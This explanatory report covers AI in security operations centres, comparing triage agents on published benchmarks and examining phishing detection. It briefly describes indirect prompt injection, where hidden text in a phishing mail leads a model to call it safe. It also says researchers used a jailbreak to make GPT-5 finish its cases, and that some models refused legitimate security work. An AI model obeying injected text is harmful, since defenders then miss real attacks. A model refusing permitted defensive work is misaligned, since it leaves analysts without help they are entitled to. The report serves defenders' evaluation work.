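# AI in security operations: alert triage, phishing detection, automated response and the risks of sensitive access

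## What does a security operations centre do, and where does AI fit in?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. The team works from telemetry, the records that systems produce of their activity, such as logs, sign-in records and process histories. Nearly all of that activity is harmless, so much of the work is separating possible attacks from normal activity, and organisations increasingly use AI for parts of it. AI systems now rank alerts, summarise cases, judge suspicious mail and look for flaws in source code. Some can also lock an account or disconnect a machine from the network.

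The typical security operations centre (SOC) has ten full-time staff and operates around the clock, according to the 2025 survey by SANS, a security training institute. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers of analyst. Tier 1 analysts, often the most junior, are the first to review each alert. An alert is a notice from a detection rule or model that some recorded activity may be an attack. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that Tier 1 escalates. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no rule has flagged, and Tier 4 manages the centre.

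### One alert, from sign-in to containment

Suppose a clerk signs in to a company's Microsoft account from Leeds at 9.10, and at 9.50 someone signs in to the same account from a country 2,000 km away. Each sign-in leaves a record with the user's name, the time, the network address, the owner of that network, the browser, the operating system and the application opened. The record also gives a location, which is only inferred from the network address.

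These records go into the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects telemetry, makes it searchable and raises alerts. NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, lists operating systems, network devices, cloud services and EDR (endpoint detection and response) among the sources that feed a SIEM. EDR is software on each machine that records activity and can isolate the machine. Most SOCs depend on both SIEM and EDR. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said endpoint alerts trigger a response, 78% said automated SIEM alerts do, and 77% said reports from users do.

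*Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026), a detection rule from the SIEM vendor Elastic, covers the clerk's case. It groups the last 90 minutes of successful sign-ins by user and region, then calculates how fast the user would have had to travel between regions. It fires when the distance is at least 500 km and the implied speed is at least 800 km/h. The clerk's sign-ins were 2,000 km and 40 minutes apart, which implies a speed of 3,000 km/h, so the rule fires and marks the alert as high severity. Elastic schedules the rule to run every 30 minutes, so the alert can come up to half an hour after the second sign-in.

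A Tier 1 analyst performs triage, deciding whether to dismiss the alert or escalate it. Many innocent causes would produce the same record. Elastic lists private networks (VPNs) that send an employee's traffic out through a distant region, mobile carriers that route internet connections through a regional hub, and virtual desktops hosted in a cloud provider's data centre. If the clerk had only switched on a VPN and the analyst locked the account, that would be a false positive, meaning harmless activity treated as an attack. A false negative is an attack treated as harmless, such as when the analyst assumes the clerk used a VPN and closes the alert while a thief reads the clerk's mail. Some SOCs use another label for activity that was suspicious but authorised. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* calls this a "benign true positive" and gives the example of a penetration test, an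 attack that a company orders against itself.

If a VPN doesn't explain the two sign-ins, the analyst looks for other evidence. Elastic's instructions are to compare the browser and operating system at the two locations, because an intruder's session almost always differs from the user's. The analyst then checks who owns the second network, since ordinary employees rarely sign in from rented servers. Next, the analyst reviews the applications that the account opened and any change made just afterwards, such as a new phone number for sign-in codes, which an intruder may add to get back in later. The analyst also asks the clerk about the sign-ins.

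Containment is an action meant to stop an intrusion, such as isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. Here it means cancelling the account's open sessions, forcing a new sign-in and resetting the password. The order and completeness of the steps matter. Permissions that the account has granted to outside applications remain valid after a password reset, so an analyst who only changes the password may leave the intruder with access.

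Containment can itself cause harm. Microsoft gives the example of a senior executive on holiday who must approve a large last-minute order. The system blocks the executive from the ordering application because the request comes from an unusual country.

### More alerts than people

Most published figures on alert volume come from companies that sell a remedy for it. The share of alerts that nobody investigates varies a good deal between them:

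- Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst, surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, the company's own account, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000. The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated.
- The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners in North America for Crogl, another AI vendor. As CIO Dive reports, they received 4,330 alerts a day on average and investigated 37% of them.
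- Dropzone AI, also a vendor, found that 55% of alerts go uninvestigated and that 2% of organisations fully investigate every one, according to Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*.
- Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS paper, puts the load on enterprises at upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half uninvestigated in many organisations. SANS names the company TandemTrace as the paper's sponsor.

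A few very large organisations raise Prophet's mean far above its median, which explains part of the spread. A headline figure in the thousands is therefore a poor guide to the typical SOC. The surveys may also count different things as one alert.

But even at the lowest figures, a team has too little time. In Kohgadai's survey, the median investigation took about 45 minutes. A hundred of those a day would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, and ten people working five days a week can cover only about seven shifts a day. SANS gives an example with a heavier load, in which 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

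Teams cope by leaving alerts uninvestigated or by switching off the rules that raise them. Kohgadai reports that 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. Sixty percent said they had ignored or never investigated an alert that later turned out to matter, because the incident behind it put customer data at risk or disrupted the business.

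The other complaint is slowness. In the same survey, alerts waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst opened them, and a thorough investigation then took about 75 minutes on average. Kohgadai compares this with "breakout time", the time a criminal intruder takes to move from the first machine to another, which the security company CrowdStrike puts at 29 minutes on average. In the clerk's case, the intruder could have reached other machines before Tier 1 had read the alert.

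Most alerts in the queue are harmless, which makes sorting them hard to automate well. The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks. If 20 alerts in 1,000 come from attacks, the base rate is 2%. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to AI rose 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. A system that dismissed every alert in that group would have been right 94% of the time but caught nothing, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a triage system.

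### Playbooks, classifiers and agents

Automation in the SOC is older than language models. A fixed playbook is a list of actions that software carries out whenever a specified event occurs. The software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, writes that such actions can complement human responders without replacing them, and warns that a SOAR is not a "set and forget" tool. When earlier steps have classified a sign-in as malicious, a playbook from the security company Palo Alto Networks blocks the account, leaves the password reset to a person, and isolates the machine if the company's EDR software runs on it.

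A playbook can also close an alert. For the executive on the island, Microsoft suggests one that looks up the person's out-of-office status and closes the alert if the details match. It recommends excluding administrators, because a stolen administrator account can do more damage. People wrote every branch of such a playbook in advance, so its behaviour is easy to predict, but it can't sensibly handle a case they did not foresee.

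A trained classifier replaces the hand-written condition with a pattern learned from past data. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection learns where each user normally signs in from, over the first 14 days or ten sign-ins, whichever comes first. It then compares new sign-ins with that history and ignores VPNs and places that colleagues regularly use. Elastic's speed rule keeps no such history, so it treats a frequent traveller the same as someone who never travels. Learned detections have gaps too, though. Microsoft's related detection for "unfamiliar sign-in properties" stays off for at least five days for a new user, until it has gathered enough history. Elastic still lists frequent travellers among the likely false alarms for its machine-learning detector *Unusual Country for an Azure Activity Logs Event*. A classifier of this sort produces only a score or a label, so a person or a playbook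 has to decide what to do with it.

An agent is a language model that chooses and uses tools, such as log searches or commands, over several steps. Given the clerk's alert, for example, an agent might search the SIEM for the account's other activity, look up the owner of the second network and write a verdict with its reasons. The model chooses each step based on the last result rather than following a fixed sequence. A SANS briefing describes a more far-reaching example, Dropzone AI's product, which reads staff calendars for travel plans and questions employees over Slack or Microsoft Teams about logins that look odd. A good Tier 1 analyst would make roughly the same checks, which require access to the calendar of everyone in the company.

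Agents are also used in large networks. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) describes a system of agents in the core of a telecom operator's 5G network. Its builders report that it cut average detection and response times by 40%.

In practice the three overlap. A classifier may raise the alert, an agent may investigate it and a playbook may lock the account, and the whole chain then has wider permissions than any one part.

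### What the systems read and what they can change

Five uses of AI recur in security operations, and they need quite different access. Code review is included because Habibzadeh and colleagues count the search for flaws in source code among a SOC's tasks.

| Use | What the system must read | What it may be allowed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts, sign-in records, process histories; sometimes calendars and chat replies | The priority of an alert, or whether it stays open |
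| Case summaries | All the telemetry and analysts' notes attached to a case | The text of the case file |
| Phishing detection | Message text, headers, links, attachments and the history of the sender | Where a message goes: inbox, quarantine or deletion; lists of blocked senders |
| Code review | Source code and proposed changes; sometimes build settings | Comments on the code; in some set-ups, the code itself |
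| Automated response | The verdict on a case, plus lists of machines, accounts and their owners | Network connections, open sessions, passwords and accounts |

The first two uses have more influence than the right-hand column suggests. A triage system that can only close alerts still determines which attacks a person sees, and a summary affects the judgement of an analyst who reads it instead of the logs.

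The middle column raises a different problem because outsiders write much of what these systems read. An attacker writes the phishing message and can often choose some of the text that ends up in a log. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that a model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted fact. For example, a line in a phishing message, invisible to the recipient, could lead the model to classify the message as safe. Speed rules and ordinary playbooks have no comparable weakness because they do not interpret prose.

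### Adoption and trust in late 2026

Estimates of how common these systems are depend on what counts as using AI. The broadest measure includes any use at all, even an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot. Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, sponsored by the security company Horizon3.ai, found that 79% were using AI or machine-learning tools in mid-2026, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from another vendor, reports AI in 77% of security stacks, and Ponemon's survey puts adoption of some form of AI at 62%.

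Fewer SOCs use AI in regular operation. Kohgadai reports that 40% of respondents ran AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. In Dropzone's survey, published in November, 39% had it in full production. Fewer still use agents. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports an October survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams actively used agents, 20% ran a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within 12 to 24 months and 20% had no plans. Together, the surveys suggest that most SOCs had some AI by late 2026, about four in ten relied on it in daily operation, and perhaps a quarter used agents.

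Security teams' trust in AI lagged behind their use of it. In Ponemon's survey, 44% called AI effective in the SOC on its own. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) of 100 security leaders, 84% agreed that agents should be doing Tier 1 work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. One of Flashpoint's respondents said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". In Kohgadai's survey, data privacy (44%) and the lack of explanations for a verdict (41%) ranked higher as barriers than accuracy relative to human investigators (32%).

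*The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, based on a survey of 450 security leaders by the vendor Torq, found that 72% of teams were comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity and below. Kohgadai instead asked what teams actually permit. Of those respondents, 13% kept AI to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% extended that to medium-risk actions. None gave it full autonomy without supervision, and 57% of the teams using AI still had a person review every verdict before closing the alert.

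## How well do AI agents separate attacks from false alarms?

In published triage tests, some AI agents have caught nearly every attack, while one caught only 9% of them. Some of that spread comes from the model, but much of it comes from the task, especially whether the agent has to find the evidence itself. Even the good results look worse in a working SOC, where attacks are so rare that a modest error rate on harmless alerts can produce far more false alarms than there are real attacks.

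### Five designs on 1,247 alerts

ALERT-BENCH is the published test that comes closest to Tier 1 work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built it for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), using four days of recorded activity that included known attacks. They replayed the records into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised the alerts. Each agent received one alert at a time, with no supporting evidence. It could search the SIEM for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, and count how often something had happened. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert and give its reasons. The sample contained 225 alerts from attacks (18%) and 1,022 harmless ones.

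All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They differed in how they organised the work:

- Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next one, up to five.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reaches a verdict, criticises it and revises it.
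- Chain-of-Verification reaches a verdict, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best, but it still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Its scores imply that it sent analysts only one harmless alert. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

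The search tools were good enough to find most of the missed attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs, and all five missed the other 26. The misses came mainly from how the agents carried out each investigation.

### Where the investigations went wrong

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found that agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing.

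A search that finds no records is weak evidence that an alert is false, because the agent may have searched the wrong hour or field, and a single probe of a web server may leave no trace beyond the alert itself. Dismissing alerts on this basis is an easy fault to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so the dismissal is usually correct. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Those 211 were about a third of all missed attacks, so empty searches don't explain most of the misses. They may not have caused these 211 either, since alerts that leave few traces may simply be harder to judge.

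Self-review made verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine reversed 95 of its verdicts, correcting 16 errors but introducing 79 new ones. Chain-of-Verification reversed 157, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification withdrew so many escalations that it caught only 67 attack alerts, down from 121. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the same evidence.

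The agents also put no more work into dismissals than into escalations. An analyst will look at an escalated alert, but perhaps nobody will look at a dismissed one again, so agents should search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert. In all five designs, the number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions. Four of the five ran fewer searches that returned records before dismissals than before escalations. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

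### AIDA: a proposer, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among three roles played by a language model and one ordinary program. An alert passes through these steps:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and decides what to look up.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs each search and adds the result to a ledger that nobody can overwrite. It records a search that found nothing separately from a search that failed to run.
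3. After at most five searches, the Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if some specific piece of evidence is missing.
5. The Judge compares the verdict and the objection with the ledger. It escalates only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It dismisses only if there is a positive sign that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert. Otherwise it can order another round of searching, up to three rounds in all.

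One test alert concerned a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account from the same address within three minutes, concluded that a script was responsible and proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The Judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert.

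On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated about 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), of which 218 came from attacks and 12 were harmless. The five simpler designs escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. So in this sample, nearly all the extra alerts for analysts to review were real attacks that Direct-Prompt had dismissed. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest design cost under 2 cents.

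The Challenger and the Judge explain less of this improvement than one might expect. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time removing a false positive. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist wanted to dismiss, so the Strategist's own verdicts would have missed the same seven attacks. In a smaller test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other two roles raised the share of escalations that were real attacks from 91% to 98%.

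A separate judge seems to reduce false positives. When Tsegai and colleagues removed the Judge and let the Adversary decide, false positives in the 300-alert test rose from one to nine. The Adversary's contribution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the fall in misses therefore came from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions describe dismissal as the riskier decision and tell it to try other searches when the first ones return nothing. They also warn that in a scan the alert text may be the only signal. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, and it always retrieved at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. Tsegai and colleagues report no test of the simpler designs with the same instructions. With a better prompt, Direct-Prompt might have closed much of the gap at a fraction of the cost.

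### How far the ALERT-BENCH result carries

The comparison of the five designs rests on one narrow set of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from reconnaissance, the stage before a break-in. Directory enumeration, in which an intruder guesses the addresses of unlisted pages on a web server, produced 126 of these, and scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses produced the other 94.

The sample was also easier than it looks. Two of Wazuh's web-server rules raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, a better result than AIDA's, although someone would have had to know in advance which rules to choose. On a busy public website, the same errors often have innocent causes, but the sample did not test whether an agent can tell these from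 hostile ones. The developers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, and those instructions mention scanning.

The miss rate counts missed alerts rather than missed attacks. An analyst will learn of a scan that raises 126 alerts if the agent escalates any of them, but a single alert about an intruder gaining administrator rights may be the only warning of a much more serious attack. The sample contained two alerts of that kind, and AIDA missed one. It also missed all three alerts from a scan for open network services. These five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they differ most from the rest of the test.

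Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second recording with more serious attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false positives. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the records, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the dismissal. They work from the evidence the Strategist collects, so they can easily overlook what it fails to find.

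AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model. In the 300-alert test, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, caught only 9% of attack alerts.

### Why other tests give different scores

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent they had built at Amazon Web Services (AWS). They re-enacted 129 patterns from past cloud incidents in test accounts, varying the details to produce 794 cases. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14 of 475, and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms, though the paper's breakdown by attack type implies a rejection rate of about 69%. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced Tier 2 analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those figures come from operational data rather than the same cases, so the comparison is only rough.

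The agent was weakest on malicious-file alerts, where it caught 96.3% of real attacks but rejected only 47.8% of false alarms. It could read only CloudTrail, the AWS log of actions taken in an account, which does not record the programs running on a machine. When this agent lacked evidence, it apparently tended to escalate alerts, whereas the simpler agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to dismiss them. That difference could explain much of the contrast between the two sets of results.

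The agent could reach a correct verdict without understanding the incident. For each case, security engineers had listed the facts that a thorough investigation should uncover beyond the alert text. The agent found 41.9% of these facts in the attack cases.

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent much more help. Each of the 135 alerts comes with a recording of the network traffic around it, so the agent does not have to work out where to look. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 attacks and dismissed all 80 harmless alerts. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 54 attacks and dismissed 73 harmless alerts. In the larger of the two datasets, harmless and hostile traffic also came in separate files, so an agent could succeed by judging the whole recording without examining the particular alert.

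The table sets the main results side by side.

| Test and system | What the agent starts with | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt | The alert and a SIEM to search | 59.6% | 99.9% |
| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA | The alert and a SIEM to search | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| SIR-Bench, AWS's own agent | The alert and a cloud account to examine | 97.1% | 73.4% |
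| SIABench, GPT-5 | The alert and the relevant network traffic | 94.5% | 100% |
| SIABench, GPT-4o-mini | The alert and the relevant network traffic | 85.5% | 57.5% |

SIABench also includes 25 longer investigations, with several questions about each incident. The same models did much worse on these. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the questions correctly in an average case, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. One common cause was an early error that led to later ones. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from the traffic cannot determine what the file does.

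Unlike these three tests, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand alert investigations recorded in a working SOC. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor. In the CORTEX system, one agent classifies the alert, specialist agents each gather evidence on one subject, such as odd logins or new user accounts, and another agent writes the verdict. If any specialist agent recommends escalation, the system escalates the alert.

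CORTEX had a reported false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent using the same tools. Its F1 score on alerts that needed action, which falls with both missed attacks and false positives, was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. CORTEX took 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. Wei and colleagues do not report missed attacks separately, so their results cannot show whether CORTEX would avoid the main fault in ALERT-BENCH. CORTEX's F1 score is well below AIDA's 0.958, possibly because real alerts are much messier.

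### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4.1 was about a year and a half old when Tsegai and colleagues published their results, and newer models did much better than older ones on SIABench. The 40% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate for an agent built on a model from late 2026. Researchers have mostly tested recent models on related tasks that start from the premise that an attack has happened.

In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer) tested AI agents on 31 questions from a public competition. The agents had to search logs in Splunk, a widely used SIEM, to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware infection. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.8, which earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol (91.4%), Claude Fable 5 (88.4%) and Kimi K3 (87.1%).

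Some of those points probably came from memorized answers, since the competition dates from 2017 and its answers may have entered the training data. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still earned about half of the points. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%, so most of its score with tools must have come from reading the logs. This is good evidence that a current model can investigate a known incident, but it is weak evidence about triage, because every question presupposes an attack and no agent has the option of dismissing it.

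More searching did not lead to better answers here either. Claude Fable 5 made 309 tool calls over the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by less than one point.

AI agents score lower when they get fewer hints, and they have so far depended on alerts, which are large hints. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies and security alerts from ten hacked machines. The models generally found what the alerts pointed to but often missed traces that had raised no alert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across finding the problems and planning the repair, and no model's work was complete on any machine. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark of April 2026, agents had to hunt for attacks through raw Windows logs. The best of five models averaged 3.8% correct answers, according to *Agentic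 SOC explained*, a page from the security vendor Vectra AI.

Newer models sometimes refuse security work. Claude Fable 5 refused in 5 of its 93 attempts at the Splunk questions. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a known jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, before GPT-5 would complete all of their cases. A SOC would need to decide how to handle alerts that the agent refuses to examine.

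### Fifty attacks in 10,000 alerts

Attacks make up a far larger share of the tests than of a real alert queue. They made up 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench, 41% in SIABench and 18% in ALERT-BENCH. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and 50 of them come from attacks, a base rate of 0.5%.

At SIR-Bench's rates, the agent would escalate about 49 of the 50 attacks (97.1%) and about 2,650 of the 9,950 harmless alerts (26.6%). Analysts would receive about 2,700 alerts, of which only 1.8% would be real attacks. On SIR-Bench's own cases, 84% of the same agent's escalations were real attacks, because attacks made up a much larger share of those cases.

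The general formula is:

share of escalations that are real = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of attacks that the agent catches and *f* is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. When *b* is very small, the result depends mostly on *f*. In this example, if every escalation automatically locked an account to contain the threat, about 98 in 100 lockouts would be mistakes. For half of the escalations to be real, the agent would have to dismiss about 99.5% of the harmless alerts.

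Such an agent could still save a lot of work. Analysts at the median SOC in Kohgadai's survey would see 27 alerts a day instead of 100, including a real attack roughly every other day. This would cut their daily work from 75 hours to 20, which a ten-person team could manage. But analysts may stop looking carefully if 98 of every 100 escalations are false positives.

Applying the ALERT-BENCH rates to the same queue gives different results. This projection depends on the optimistic assumption that each system would keep its error rates on a new mix of alerts.

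| System | Attacks escalated, of 50 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 9,950 | Escalations that are real | Dismissals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 30 | 10 | 75% | 99.8% |
| AIDA | 48 | 117 | 29% | 99.98% |
| AWS's agent | 49 | 2,650 | 1.8% | 99.98% |

Direct-Prompt dismissed 20 of the 50 attacks, but it would seem the best of the three to the people working with it, because three-quarters of the alerts it escalates are real attacks and 99.8% of its dismissals are correct. The missed attacks hardly affect the accuracy of its dismissals because it also dismissed nearly 10,000 harmless alerts. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that over 99% of its agent's dismissals are correct even if the agent misses 40% of attacks.

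Small tests cannot show how well an agent would perform at this scale. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 80 harmless alerts in SIABench, but its true error rate on such alerts could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, the example would have 370 false positives, and only one escalation in nine would be real.

According to Vectra AI's account of Kohgadai's survey, 30% of SOC teams using AI said its verdicts matched those of experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, and another 44% said they matched 70–89% of the time. These agreement rates mislead in the same way as accuracy, because dismissing every alert in the example would produce 99.5% agreement. Spot checks are limited too, since even a reviewer who never errs would have only an 18% chance of finding any of the 20 missed attacks by re-examining 100 of Direct-Prompt's dismissals at random.

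## Can AI tell phishing from legitimate mail?

Phishing is mail that poses as a trusted sender to obtain a password, a payment or a way into a network. AI systems catch most ordinary phishing, but many also flag a lot of legitimate mail, and some miss nearly all the phishing that another AI has adapted to deceive them. How serious these errors are depends on whether the system is a filter or a triage agent. A filter judges every message before delivery, usually with no person involved. A triage agent judges only messages that got past the filter and that staff then reported as suspicious.

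### What a filter checks before delivery

Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing messages in the first three months of 2026, and 78% of the email threats it saw relied on links. At that volume, a filter has to start with checks that need little computation.

Sender authentication tests whether the owner of a domain authorised the server that sent the message. This stops criminals from forging a bank's address, but messages still pass the test if they come from a similar-looking domain the criminals registered or a supplier's real account they took over. The filter therefore also checks reputation. Microsoft lists the reputation of the sending address, the domain and the links among the signals its service uses, along with analysis of the content.

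Past correspondence helps in judging messages that pass these checks. Abnormal Security, a vendor, describes a fake Microsoft Teams alert in *Phishing Attack Mimics Microsoft Teams Alert to Steal Sensitive Information*. The sender had never written to the recipient, and the sender's domain matched none of the links in the message. Neither sign proves that a message is phishing, because a new supplier also has no history with the recipient, and many companies send newsletters whose links run through a marketing firm.

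Each signal requires more access than the last. Authentication needs only the technical headers, while judging the wording requires the full text of every message. Checking against past correspondence requires a record of who writes to whom, or the old messages themselves. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes using the old messages. For each new message, the system retrieves a few legitimate ones from the recipient's past mail and gives them to a language model along with reputation data. This is meant to reduce false positives, which tend to be high when a language model works alone, but it also means the model reads private correspondence unrelated to any attack.

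Some filters can also remove messages after delivery. Microsoft's service does this when it later identifies a message as malicious, and in June 2026 the company began extending the feature to messages in the Deleted Items folder. Such a filter needs standing permission to search every mailbox and remove mail.

### How language models score as detectors

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models on 1,500 messages, 740 of them phishing. Three were language models, and the fourth was Jev 1.13, which returns a label and a confidence value instead of text. Jev did best, catching 98% of the phishing. But only 71% of the messages it flagged were phishing, which means it also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones (38%).

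Malik and colleagues gave the models only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether the message had a link or an attachment. The models never saw the body of the message, so the test provides little evidence about how well they judge wording. Jev processed all 1,500 records in under three minutes, at about 1.5 US cents per thousand records, which suggests that AI can be fast and cheap enough to use in a filter.

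A much simpler check can come close to an AI system at detecting phishing. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a model for security work, includes a test on 1,000 messages with a baseline program that had no neural network and looked only at domains and hosting.

| System | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and hosting check | 83.8% | 0.2% | 91.8% |
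| CT0, full system | 92.6% | 6.8% | 92.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of phishing caught and the share of legitimate mail passed. The two systems score nearly the same on it, but they would behave very differently in a real mail stream. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are phishing. The simple check would catch 84 of them and stop about 20 legitimate messages, while CT0 would catch 93 and stop about 670 legitimate ones. *CT0* recommends the system for an analyst's review queue, where the analyst can correct the false positives.

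How a system uses its model also affects accuracy. CT0's balanced accuracy was 60.1% when it generated a written judgement of each message, and 92.5% when it scored six specific signals and a simple formula combined the scores.

### Phishing written by AI

Old test sets make current models look better than they are. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) had six AI agents manage an inbox. The agents safely handled every phishing message from a set of public collections, and none followed a message's instructions. Most of those collections date from the 2000s, so the messages may well have been in the models' training data.

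Tan and colleagues then had a language model write new phishing mail, using what they had learned from the agents' earlier failures. They tried it on nine other agents. Four caught less than 10% of the phishing and went along with the malicious request more than 45% of the time. The other five were much harder to deceive. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the original six agents, caught every message in a related test, including those adapted to deceive it.

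The batches were small, apparently about a dozen phishing messages each, so the percentages are rough. The scoring was also generous, since an agent that only archived or ignored a message got credit for detecting it. Even so, the gap between the best and worst agents is too large to explain by chance.

The agents recognised phishing more reliably when it relied on authority and urgency than when it read like a routine request in an ongoing project. When Tan and colleagues rewrote the messages to use authority and urgency, the two agents they retested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, caught all of them. Security training has taught people to look for the same signs, but a careful attacker can leave them out.

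Wording is becoming a weaker sign of phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compares the vocabulary of phishing and legitimate mail and finds that AI-written phishing is closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was. This makes other signals more valuable. The agents in *AgentPhishing* saw one message at a time, with no earlier mail. A system with access to past correspondence could have checked whether the supposed project existed.

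A model's score also depends on its operator's standing instructions. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, found instructions under which email agents failed on more than 97% of phishing. This is a worst case, because Litvak deliberately searched for bad instructions. People fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing in the studies Litvak cites. A buyer therefore needs to test the agent as configured, because a good result for the underlying model may not carry over.

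### Judging the mail that staff report

Reported mail is a smaller and more suspicious set of messages than incoming mail as a whole, but most of it is still harmless. A large company may receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week. The system has more time for each one and can use evidence that is too slow or costly to gather for every message. It can open a link on an isolated machine, take a screenshot of the page, and examine the attachments. It also needs less access, since in principle it only has to read the messages that staff report.

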